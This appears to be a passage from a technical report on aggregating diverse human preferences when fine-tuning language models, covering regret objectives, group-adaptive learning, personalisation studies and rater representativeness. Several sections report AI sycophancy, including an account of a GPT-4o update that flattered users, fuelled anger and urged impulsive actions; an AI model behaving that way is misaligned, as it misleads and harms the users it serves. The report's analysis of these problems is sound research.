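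The developer then needs one policy π for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues measure the regret of type k as

R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[λ log(π_k/π_ref)] − E_π[λ log(π_k/π_ref)],

where π_k is the policy trained for that type. The logarithm is the reward that DPO attributes to the type, and the formula compares its average over the type's own responses with its average over the shared policy's responses. Training repeatedly raises the weight of types with large regret and runs DPO again on the reweighted choices.

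The experiments fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on the choices of simulated labellers. In one dataset, 1,500 labellers each answered 32 poll questions according to national results for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. In the other, labellers with one of three invented personalities each made a single choice between phrases. These were the largest group regrets:

| Method | Poll questions | Personality phrases |
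|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Even mixture of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The method reduced the largest regret by 46% on the polls and 17% on the phrases, compared with ordinary DPO. Regret here is in units of the DPO reward, so we can't compare these numbers with regrets on our scale from 0 to 1.

On the polls, one group had a regret of 1.73 and the other three had none. A minimax solution would normally let the other groups lose a little to help the worst-off one, so training may have stopped too early. The weights had little room to change, since with the reported step size of 0.01, a regret of 3 in all 20 rounds would raise a group's weight by a factor of only about 1.8 relative to a group with none. Chidambaram and colleagues prove fast convergence for another variant, which only mixes the types' existing policies.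 Given one policy that always gives the brief answer and one that always gives the detailed answer, that variant would find our 20% mixture.

The regrets are also only as reliable as the types that the method discovers, because its final stage assumes that those types are correct. A minimax objective does not protect a group that the method fails to find. In the personality data, two types had exactly opposite tastes. Even with three-way choices, the best discovered policy predicted the choices of each of these types only 58% of the time, compared with about 76% for policies trained with the true labels.

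### Can comparisons support these objectives?

Even a developer who correctly identifies every labeller's type learns only differences in utility. Shirali and colleagues argue that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards should therefore not change how the developer ranks the answers.

They consider rules that score each response using only the types' rewards for that response. They prove that if the ranking must be the same for all rewards that fit the data, the score must be *affine*, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. (An increasing function of such a sum would give the same ranking.) They favour the plain average over users, because any other weights would count people unequally. The theorem rules out maximin and *Nash welfare*, which multiplies utilities.

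The proof starts from the requirement that adding a constant to any type's rewards must not affect the comparison between two responses. Shirali and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two responses' scores can depend only on how much each type's reward differs between them. The change in score from one response to a third must also equal the change from the first to the second plus the change from the second to the third. If the score is continuous, only a linear function satisfies these conditions.

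The problem for maximin is severe in our example. All three populations below make exactly the same choices:

| Type 1: brief, detailed | Type 2: brief, detailed | Maximin share of brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 50% |
| 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 1.0 | 100% |

Every utility lies between 0 and 1, so limiting the scale does not solve maximin's problem. MaxMin-RLHF has this problem because it compares reward levels across models fitted only to choices. The developer needs to know where each type's utilities lie on a common scale. Ratings could show this if everyone used the rating scale in the same way. Comparisons with an option that everyone values equally, perhaps no answer, could also show it, but it is hard to be sure that such an option exists.

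The other three objectives give the same policy for all three populations. Average welfare does so because it is affine. The theorem doesn't apply to squared regret or minimax group regret, because neither scores a response using only the rewards for that response. A type's regret is its reward for its favourite response minus its reward for the response given, so a constant added to both cancels. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for the Borda count. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also defines regret so that adding a constant to the rewards has no effect.

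The drawback of this solution is that Chernoff's objection to minimax regret applies here too. Suppose the developer adds a bulleted answer that gives type 1 users 0.62 and type 2 users nothing. The minimax policy never uses it, but increases the share of brief answers from 20% to 22% because type 1 users now have a better favourite, and so a larger regret.

Measuring each type's gain over the reference policy would also cancel the constants, but it can prevent any improvement. Our two types want opposite things, so any move away from the reference makes one of them worse off. Maximising the smallest gain therefore keeps the reference policy, even if it is a bad one. Mo and colleagues describe a similar pull towards the baseline in regression.

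Using regret also involves a value judgement about utility levels, which comparisons don't reveal. Minimax group regret picks the policy that maximin would pick if every type got the same utility from its favourite answer. In our example, type 1 users get at most 0.6 and type 2 users get at most 0.9. A developer has a reason to reject minimax regret if they think type 1 users deserve priority because even their best answer serves them poorly, but they would need more than comparisons to act on that view.

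All the objectives also depend on another of the theorem's assumptions, that all types choose with the same sharpness, meaning their choices are equally sensitive to differences in utility. Suppose type 2 users' choices are twice as sensitive as those of type 1 users. Their choices would then imply a preference of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the minimax share of brief answers would rise from 20% to 33%. If they were three times as sensitive, the implied preference would be only 0.27, and even the policy with the highest average welfare would switch to the brief answer.

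## How much do the guarantees improve if the model can adapt to known groups?

In the running example, the best single policy averages 0.60, and giving each type its favourite answer averages 0.72. The gain is larger for a developer who has only comparisons. With a choice sharpness of 10, a single policy trained on those comparisons always gives the brief answer and averages 0.40. If the developer knows which type made each choice, the comparisons are no longer misleading, because within each type most choices go to the better answer.

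To get this gain, the developer must know a user's group when the model answers, not only when labellers choose. Group labels that exist only in the training data can reveal the utilities, but the developer must still give everyone the same policy. The group must also predict preferences. As an earlier section showed, guessing a user's type doesn't help if the guess is right less than about 73% of the time. Finally, the developer needs enough data on each group, which is hard to get when groups overlap, for example when one person is over 45, a programmer and a parent.

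### One policy for overlapping groups

If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning (NLHF) separately in each. When groups overlap, some users belong to several but can each receive only one mixture of answers. The developer could treat every combination of memberships as a separate group, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, most of them with few members.

Brodkey and colleagues avoid splitting the data this way. Their method, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), takes one prompt with a fixed list of m answers and needs one comparison from each user. It keeps a *specialist* for every group, which is a probability for each answer, and gives each specialist a weight. Training then repeats three steps:

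1. Take a new user and mix the specialists of all the groups that the user belongs to, according to their weights.
2. Draw one answer from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
3. In each of the user's groups, move the specialist towards the winner, staying within the KL limit. Raise its weight if it favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did.

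The final policy is the average of all the mixtures that training went through. New users make no comparisons, because the policy needs only their group memberships.

The guarantee limits the margin (win rate minus loss rate) by which another policy could beat this one in a group. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for all groups at once, no single policy within the KL limit beats GLHF's in group k by more than

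ε_k = 8√(RH / (T p_k)) + 8RH / (T p_k).

T is the number of users who made a comparison, and p_k is the group's share of the population. R is m − 1 if the developer chooses pairs as in step 2, and m(m − 1)/2 if every pair is equally likely. H is the sum of the KL limit τ, log(2K/δ) and log(K(1 + ½ log(T + 1))), with the last term replaced by 1 if it is less than 1. The error therefore depends mainly on T p_k, the expected number of users in the group, and only logarithmically on the number of groups.

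For example, suppose a developer knows ten yes-or-no facts about each of 100,000 users, and each fact divides them in half. There are two answers, any policy is allowed, and δ is 5%. Grouping users by each fact separately gives 20 overlapping groups, and ε_k is 0.13 for all of them. If the developer instead treats each of the 1,024 combinations of facts as a group, the bound exceeds 5, which is useless because a margin can't exceed 1. However, the guarantee for the 20 groups doesn't apply to a particular combination, such as older programmers without children.

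It also doesn't cover the whole population unless the developer lists "everyone" as a group. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all get 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second kind achieves half of the possible welfare in each group but only a third in the population, because both groups include the second kind.

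### What the groups have to tell the developer

The proof that bounds NLHF's distortion also works within a group. A group's average welfare under GLHF is at least h/g times what its own best single policy would achieve, minus 2ε_k/β. When β is 10, h/g is one fifth. GLHF thus gives every listed group the guarantee that NLHF gives only to the population as a whole.

The factor itself doesn't improve, because the groups may have nothing to do with preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove this with the population from the earlier lower bound, in which one unknown answer is the best and every comparison is equally likely to go either way. They make group membership independent of taste, as it might be if the developer sorted users by birthday, so neither the comparisons nor the groups contain any information about which answer is best. A policy that varies its answers between members of a group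 has the same average welfare as one that gives them all the average mixture of those answers, so the earlier limit still applies.

Groups that do predict preferences get a much better guarantee. The earlier limit on NLHF's regret also holds for GLHF within each group, with ε_k/(2h) added for sampling error. That limit depends on how far the best single policy falls short of giving everyone their favourite. The table applies the regret limit to groups with different mixes of our two types, assuming unlimited comparisons, no KL limit and a β of 10. The regret limit is then four times the gap between the first two columns of figures, so a group whose members share a favourite loses nothing.

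| Group | Best single policy | Everyone's favourite | Loss is at most | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All type 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| All type 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% type 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 90% type 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 60% type 1 (everyone) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The bound is looser for the group with 90% type 1 than for the group with 90% type 2 because the minority in the first group has much more at stake. In both groups, though, the majority's choice is the right one, so even an imperfect grouping can eliminate the error that comparisons cause in the mixed population.

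A tight KL limit removes much of the gain from adapting. With an even reference policy and the earlier example's limit of 0.1, adapting raises average welfare from 0.544 to 0.60, less than half of the gain available without the limit.

### Coffee and a blue sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the same coffee ratings as NLHF. One group included everyone, and the others were people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who work from home. Each respondent in the training data supplied one comparison, and the researchers used other respondents' ratings to measure welfare.

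The second study is exploratory and uses no human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. These were the average distortions in the worst-served group:

| Method | Coffee | Sky question |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
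| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, equal chance for each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, serving the coffees at random would have closed about four-fifths of the gap between NLHF and GLHF. NLHF had moved towards the coffees that most people liked, at the expense of groups with different tastes. Across the whole population, distortion fell only from 1.005 under NLHF to 0.992 under GLHF, a gain of roughly 1% in average welfare. Distortion can be below 1 because the benchmark is a single policy. Adapting therefore helped the groups that disagreed with the majority far more than it helped the average person. In the sky study, choosing answers at random did badly, partly because two of the six answers were false.

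These results probably overstate how much adapting to arbitrary groups would help. The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before fixing the groups. They also compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups. Four coffees, or six answers to one question, vary far less than the prompts and responses that a language model handles.

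### From groups to individuals

Earlier work on personalised RLHF mostly tried to fit the model to each user. In 2024, Li, Lipton and Leqi extended DPO to learn a language model and a model of its users together. Each user gets a short list of numbers, which the system places before the prompt as if it were text. The list is a weighted mix of components that all users share, so the system only has to learn the weights from a new user's choices. Part of the training ignores who the user is, which produces a default for users the system has no data on. Group robust preference optimisation, also from 2024, gives the model a group label and minimises the largest training loss of any group. As Brodkey and colleagues point out, a group whose loss is below the maximum can still do much worse than the best it could achieve, which GLHF's guarantee rules out.

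Sharing components between users works only if the system can learn those components from the data. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a model in which a user's reward is a weighted sum of features. The system learns the features from all users' data and each user's weights from that user's data. Kang requires the users' weights to cover, together, every direction in which an error in the features could change someone's best response. For example, if users care about length and hardly at all about formality, their choices provide little evidence about whether the system measures formality correctly.

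Regret is measured against giving each user their own best response, and it adds up as the system serves one user after another. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate keeps total regret below a fixed ceiling, however long it runs. If the condition fails, Kang proves that total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, most regret came early, and the total levelled off within 200,000 rounds.

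Kang describes the condition as necessary and sufficient, but its necessity may be trivial, because the theorems' other assumptions seem to guarantee that it holds. The theorems assume that the possible reward functions form a compact set and that, under each one, every user's best response beats all others by some fixed margin. The condition could fail only if some possible reward functions scored responses almost identically for every user but recommended different ones, and the fixed margin rules this out. The margin assumption is also demanding, since the two best responses to a prompt are often nearly equal. The explanation of why diversity helps is still useful. Disagreement between users misleads a single reward model, but it provides information about the features once the developer knows who made each choice.

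### Leaving the weights until later

Users often differ in how much weight they give each of several qualities. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that a developer who expects these weights to vary should keep the qualities separate during training and combine them only when the model is used.

Suppose the brief answer scores 1.0 for concision and 0.2 for thoroughness, and the detailed one scores 0.3 and 0.9. A developer trains with weights of 0.4 on concision and 0.6 on thoroughness, which value the detailed answer at 0.66 and the brief one at 0.52. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.05, the trained model gives the detailed answer 94% of the time. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values the brief answer at 0.84 and the detailed one at 0.42, and so gets 0.44 on average from this model. A system that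 generated both answers and then applied the user's weights would give 0.84. Gans proves that applying the weights after generation does better whenever the weights at use sometimes favour a different response from the one favoured in training and λ is small enough. He calls the loss from fixing the weights early a "capability tax".

The proof compares training with an ideal system that knows the user's weights and can pick the best of all possible responses. A real system has to generate candidates first, and Gans accepts that training is better when there is no time to generate many. Choosing among candidates may be starting to take less compute, though. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) finds that ordinary models already produce well-personalised answers among their candidates, but general-purpose reward models usually fail to pick them out. A network with about a million parameters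 recovered most of the gain achieved by specially trained reward models with billions. *Rewarded soups* (2023) instead fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each reward, then blends the copies' parameters in the proportions a user wants. This needs no extra candidates, but it relies on an observed regularity of neural networks that theory doesn't fully explain.

Late weighting can also adapt a safety rule without training a new model. A single classifier can estimate the probability that a response is acceptable, and the developer can choose a threshold for each setting. If showing a bad response is nine times as harmful as withholding a good one, the system should show only responses whose probability of being acceptable is at least 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

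### What have real users gained?

The best direct test is *PRISM-X*, in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic one, one fine-tuned on everybody's ratings, one that also used the person's own ratings through Li and colleagues' method, and one given a written description of the person. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but using a person's own ratings added only a marginal gain over pooling everyone's.

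Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model does so well partly because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a model trained on everyone can learn to adapt to the prompt. In this report's example, users who want detail may already reveal that by how they ask.

Other studies differ on the size of the benefit. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants who read pairs of assistant responses to everyday situations preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that human judges considered 54.6% of personalised responses no better than generic ones. The judges were not the users for whom the responses were personalised, so they may have missed improvements that only those users would notice.

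### Reasons to keep one policy

A developer who adapts the model needs information about its users, and inferred information is often wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to check a model's inferences about people from their real conversations. Of the inferences they doubted, 54% generalised too far, such as the inference that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. Models also overestimated how much information was relevant, selecting 40% to 60% of a user's attributes for a given prompt, while human annotators selected about 20%. Privacy is another reason for restraint. Participants in *PRISM-X* were more comfortable with systems that ask for their preferences than with systems that infer them from demographics or past chats.

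Fairness rules may prevent a model from adapting to some useful groups. Two of the groups in the coffee study are defined by age and sex, and a law or company policy may forbid a model from answering women and men differently. Gans notes that fairness criteria vary between jurisdictions and change over time. He sees this as another reason for late weighting, because a developer can then change the rule without retraining the predictor. But a rule that bans the use of a trait removes the gain from adapting to it, even if the developer applies the weights late.

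GLHF's guarantee measures only what a group prefers, not whether answers are true or safe. If members of a group prefer a false answer, the policy that scores best for them gives them that answer. Fine-tuning on individual preferences can also damage abilities that everyone relies on. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), it substantially reduced both safety and reasoning on two of three datasets. The model barely changed on the third, which offered little room for personalisation.

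It is less clear whether adapting makes models more *sycophantic*, meaning readier to agree with users who are wrong. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds that systems which extract memories from earlier chats are more sycophantic than models that simply read the chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, although information about the user did not have this effect on GPT 5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), eight of nine models did not agree more often with false beliefs about philosophy questions when they had personal information about the user. The effect seems to depend on the model and on how it stores information about the user. Fine-tuning on pooled preferences isn't a safe alternative either, since both fine-tuned models in *PRISM-X*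 became more sycophantic.

A personalised model can also have effects that don't come from personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their sense of closeness to the model changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised.

The resources needed to adapt vary widely with the method. In *PRISM-X*, putting a description of the user into the prompt used 38 times as many tokens as the fine-tuned models did, and people liked the result less. GLHF has to store every intermediate policy, which is easy for four coffees but impractical for a large language model.

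Many of these objections are weaker if the developer first removes false and unsafe candidates for everyone, and then adapts only qualities such as length and tone to what users say they want. In our example, the model could give the detailed answer by default, with a setting for brief ones. Type 2 users, who have the most at stake, would get their favourite answer without changing anything. Even if only half of type 1 users changed the setting, average welfare would rise from 0.60 to 0.66, and nobody would be worse off.

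## Do the guarantees still hold for real users?

A setting for brief answers helps only to the extent that the developer's data accurately reflect what users want. Like every guarantee so far, the calculation assumes that the people in the data resemble the users, that they saw the relevant answers, that their choices show what is good for them, and that they answered honestly. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first two assumptions and much less on the others.

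### Who supplies the comparisons?

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and he lists the raters' demographics among the field's open questions. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers mostly described how raters compare answers, but disclosed little about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and that Anthropic's were largely white. Current workforces may be quite different.

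The number of raters matters as well as the number of comparisons. HH, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons made by only 115 people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Even if these 115 were a random sample of users, the standard error of type 2's share in the running example would be 4.6 percentage points, however many pairs each person judged. That error is harmless in the example, because the detailed answer is better on average whenever type 2 makes up more than 20% of users. But a group that makes up 1% of users would be missing from about three in ten such samples.

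For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much more varied group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider. Their rankings of the models depended on where they came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this difference is probably chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

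One of the PRISM experiments is effectively a treatment-choice problem. Kirk and colleagues drew a small sample of participants, adopted the model that this sample rated highest, and measured how well the choice suited other people. They repeated this many times with different kinds of samples. Smaller samples more often led to a model with lower average welfare. In the American data, samples of 100 men led to worse choices for the population than representative samples of 100 did. Samples of 100 white participants appeared to lead to better choices for the population than representative samples, but they left non-white participants worse off. No sample could have satisfied everyone, since American participants gave the most popular model's answer the top rating only 45% of the time when they saw it beside answers from three other models.

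A larger study found that users' preferences differ more by age than by ethnicity or politics. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to hold the same conversation with two anonymous models at once and choose the better one. All three authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, one model from the French company Mistral came first with people under 35 and fifth with those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. We can't infer from these differences how much welfare is at stake, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically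 indistinguishable.

People within a country also disagree, so recruiting raters from the right countries isn't enough. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In all five countries, people's choices centred on balanced responses, but substantial numbers leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

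*PLURAL* (2026) uses an existing values survey from 92 countries instead of recruiting new raters. It turns the answers into about 500,000 synthetic preferences, which represent people in 20 of those countries. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged responses from models trained on these data to be more representative of their national values. But synthetic preferences are only predictions of what people would choose, and if the predictions share an error, producing more of them won't remove it.

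### What people ask and what they see

When users judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, their tastes can affect both what they ask and which answer they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained on such data may wrongly predict that other people would like those answers too.

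To measure the problem, they used a dialogue dataset with two kinds of prompt, ordinary requests for help and attempts to get harmful answers. Some simulated users cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and the experiment varied how often they wrote the kind of prompt that matched their concern. The reward models knew each user's concern and had to predict choices on both kinds of prompt. When users had written only matching prompts, all three reward models scored below 55% on the other kind, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched prompts. It also improved when the model learned one description of the text for all users and a separate score for each concern, and more so when training discouraged that description from encoding the kind of prompt. These fixes require the developer to know what each user cares about, which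 preference data rarely record.

Confounding does no harm if the same kinds of people keep asking the same questions. The developer then wants the average preference of the people who send each prompt, which the data contain. Suppose type 1 users, who prefer the brief answer by 0.2, send 90% of requests for a quick definition, and type 2 users, who prefer the detailed answer by 0.8, send the rest. The brief answer is better on average by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10. If the model then becomes popular with type 2 users and they send 40% of these requests, the detailed answer is better by 0.20, but the old data still favour the brief one.

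In PRISM, people's backgrounds partly predicted their topics. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel. But 84% of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be, so similar questions usually came from people of varied backgrounds. They often disagreed even when they had asked the same thing.

Features of the answers can also be hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets in which truthful answers also tended to follow instructions well, then tested the reward model on examples where the two qualities conflicted.

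| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar examples | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the full source dataset, the correlation is 0.63. A developer who tests the reward model only on similar examples would hardly notice the problem, because accuracy on them falls by less than two points. Fine-tuning can expose it, since the new policy may produce combinations of qualities that were rare in the training data.

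Sometimes raters never see the kind of answer they would have preferred. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 language models and found that almost all the English answers expressed secular values and emphasized personal autonomy. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

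The candidate responses determined what fine-tuning could teach. Models fine-tuned towards a particular value did little better than the original model at expressing it when the candidates were ordinary, but beat the original roughly 70% to 90% of the time when the candidates were varied. An AI judge made the choices in both training and testing, so this experiment measures whether a model can learn a preference from the candidates, not whether people were happier with the result.

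A narrow list of candidates also weakens the theorems on regret and distortion, because their benchmarks include only the answers on the list. If every candidate is secular, a policy can have zero regret while a religious user gets little from any of them. Varied candidates solve this problem, but they resemble the reference policy's usual answers less, which can make RLHF's distortion much worse under a KL limit. This doesn't affect the guarantee for Nash learning.

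The team used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Unlike HH, it records who made each choice. The median person made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore use it to test methods that need several choices from one person or several people's judgements of one prompt.

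### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

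Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results. An A/B test avoids many of the problems described so far, since real users write their own prompts and are randomly assigned a version. It failed here because it measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

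Suppose that average approval and average welfare differ by at most d for every policy. Then a policy's regret in welfare, measured against the best single policy, is at most its regret in approval plus 2d, by the same argument that gave the 2Δ limit for errors in estimated welfare. If regret in approval is 0.02 and d is 0.05, regret in welfare could be as high as 0.12, and more ratings can reduce only the 0.02 that comes from regret in approval.

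In the running example, suppose the developer adds a flattering answer that both types rate at 0.8 but that gives them 0.3 in welfare. Assume the ratings of the other two answers are accurate. A policy that always flatters has zero regret when measured by approval, but its welfare is 0.30 below that of the detailed answer.

We can't tell from OpenAI's account how large d was. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of harm to users, overall or by group. To measure d, a developer could randomly assign people to different policies for several weeks and record how they fared afterwards, separately for each type of user. The five-day study of relationship advice in the last section followed people over time, but people can feel closer to a model without benefiting from its advice.

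After the withdrawal, OpenAI decided that poor behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer a choice of default personalities, because a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

PRISM also found a gap between what people say they want and what they choose. Participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, though differences in the conversations may explain part of this. They also gave lower ratings to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", but Kirk and colleagues point to evidence that human-like models can harm the people who want them.

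Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. In two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100 and, for 18.6% of prompts, reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Thirteen points is 0.13 on our scale, about two-thirds of the average difference between the brief and the detailed answer. The errors tended to go in one direction, so a larger sample wouldn't cancel them out.

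Discarding inconsistent annotators can exclude people with mild preferences, who also choose inconsistently but whose preferences still count towards average welfare. If such people are more common in one group, discarding them also makes the sample less representative.

### What if raters exaggerate?

Ratings can show how strongly people feel, but they also give people a reason to exaggerate. In the running example, honest ratings average 0.40 for the brief answer and 0.60 for the detailed one. If type 1 users rate the brief answer 1 and the detailed one 0, the averages become 0.64 and 0.36, and the developer serves the brief answer. Each type 1 user gains 0.2 and each type 2 user loses 0.8. Type 2 users can't reverse the result by exaggerating too, because the brief answer still wins, 0.60 to 0.40. Once everyone exaggerates this way, choosing the answer with the higher average rating is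 the same as taking a majority vote.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for people whose utilities are linear in known features, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. One strategyproof rule holds a separate vote on every choice the model will face and counts only which option each person prefers. Another, *random dictatorship*, follows the preferences of one person picked at random, and a single model can reproduce its average effect.

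| Rule | Share of brief answers | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average of honest ratings | 0% | 0.60 |
| Highest average of exaggerated ratings | 100% | 0.40 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0.40 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0.48 |

In this example, a developer who picks the better of these two strategyproof rules gives up 0.12 in average welfare. That is worthwhile only if people would otherwise exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove what raters could gain by misreporting, but don't measure how often raters do it. Paid labellers who never use the finished model have little reason to lie, while an organised group using a product's feedback buttons may have more. For developers who have only noisy comparisons, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

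### Borrowing evidence from other populations

Doctors and governments often have to rely on studies of people unlike those they serve. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, consider a planner who has several such studies and no data on the target population. Study k estimates the effect of a new treatment as τ̂_k, with standard error σ_k. The planner gives the studies weights w_k that add up to one, and adopts the treatment if

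Σ_k w_k τ̂_k ≥ 0.

How well a set of weights works depends on the standard error of the weighted average, s = √(Σ_k w_k² σ_k²), and on b, the largest bias the average could have because the studied populations differ from the target.

Suppose the treatment would really benefit the target population by t. The weighted average then has an expected value of at least t − b, so the planner wrongly rejects the treatment with a probability of at most Φ((b − t)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That mistake loses t in welfare. The largest regret is therefore the maximum, over all values of t from zero up, of

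t × Φ((b − t)/s).

The same limit applies if the treatment is harmful, and the planner picks the weights that minimize the limit. Without bias, the limit is 0.17s, as in Hirano and Porter's result. If the planner can't bound how much the target differs from the studies, not even for one of them, b is infinite and so is the largest regret, whatever the weights.

Ishihara and Kitagawa don't discuss language models, so applying their rule to fine-tuning is an inference. Each pool of raters becomes a study, and the treatment is a new policy or answer. Suppose a developer has 5,000 ratings of each of two answers from paid labellers and 50 ratings of each from a random sample of users. The standard errors of the average difference are then at most about 0.01 and 0.1. Everything depends on how far labellers' average preference could be from users'. These figures follow from the formula:

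| Labellers may differ from users by up to | Weight on labellers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 82% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 0.015 |
| 0.075 or more | 0% | 0.017 |

Once the possible difference reaches 0.075, the developer should ignore the 5,000 labellers and rely on the 50 users. A small random sample of users can therefore be more useful than a much larger sample of other people. With no user data and a possible difference of 0.05, the largest regret would be 0.034. Recruiting more labellers would raise it towards 0.05, because a more precise average reflects the labellers' bias more reliably.

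The hard part is justifying the bound. Ishihara and Kitagawa suggest letting it grow with the measured differences between populations, and they use the studies themselves to estimate how fast. Their application uses 14 trials of job-training programmes in eight countries to advise Japan, Britain and Peru, and the measured differences include age, sex and national unemployment. A developer could use age, country and language in the same way, and check how much preferences vary between groups of raters. But this assumes that users who never rate anything differ from raters no more than we would expect from their measured traits.

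The developer also needs estimates of utility, not just win rates. With anonymous comparisons and a choice sharpness of 10, the average difference in the running example is known only to within ±0.324, even among the labellers themselves. Any difference between labellers and users adds to this uncertainty. Ishihara and Kitagawa consider only rules that never randomise. If the bound is large compared with the standard errors, a mixture of answers would have a smaller maximum regret, although they find the improvement isn't large.

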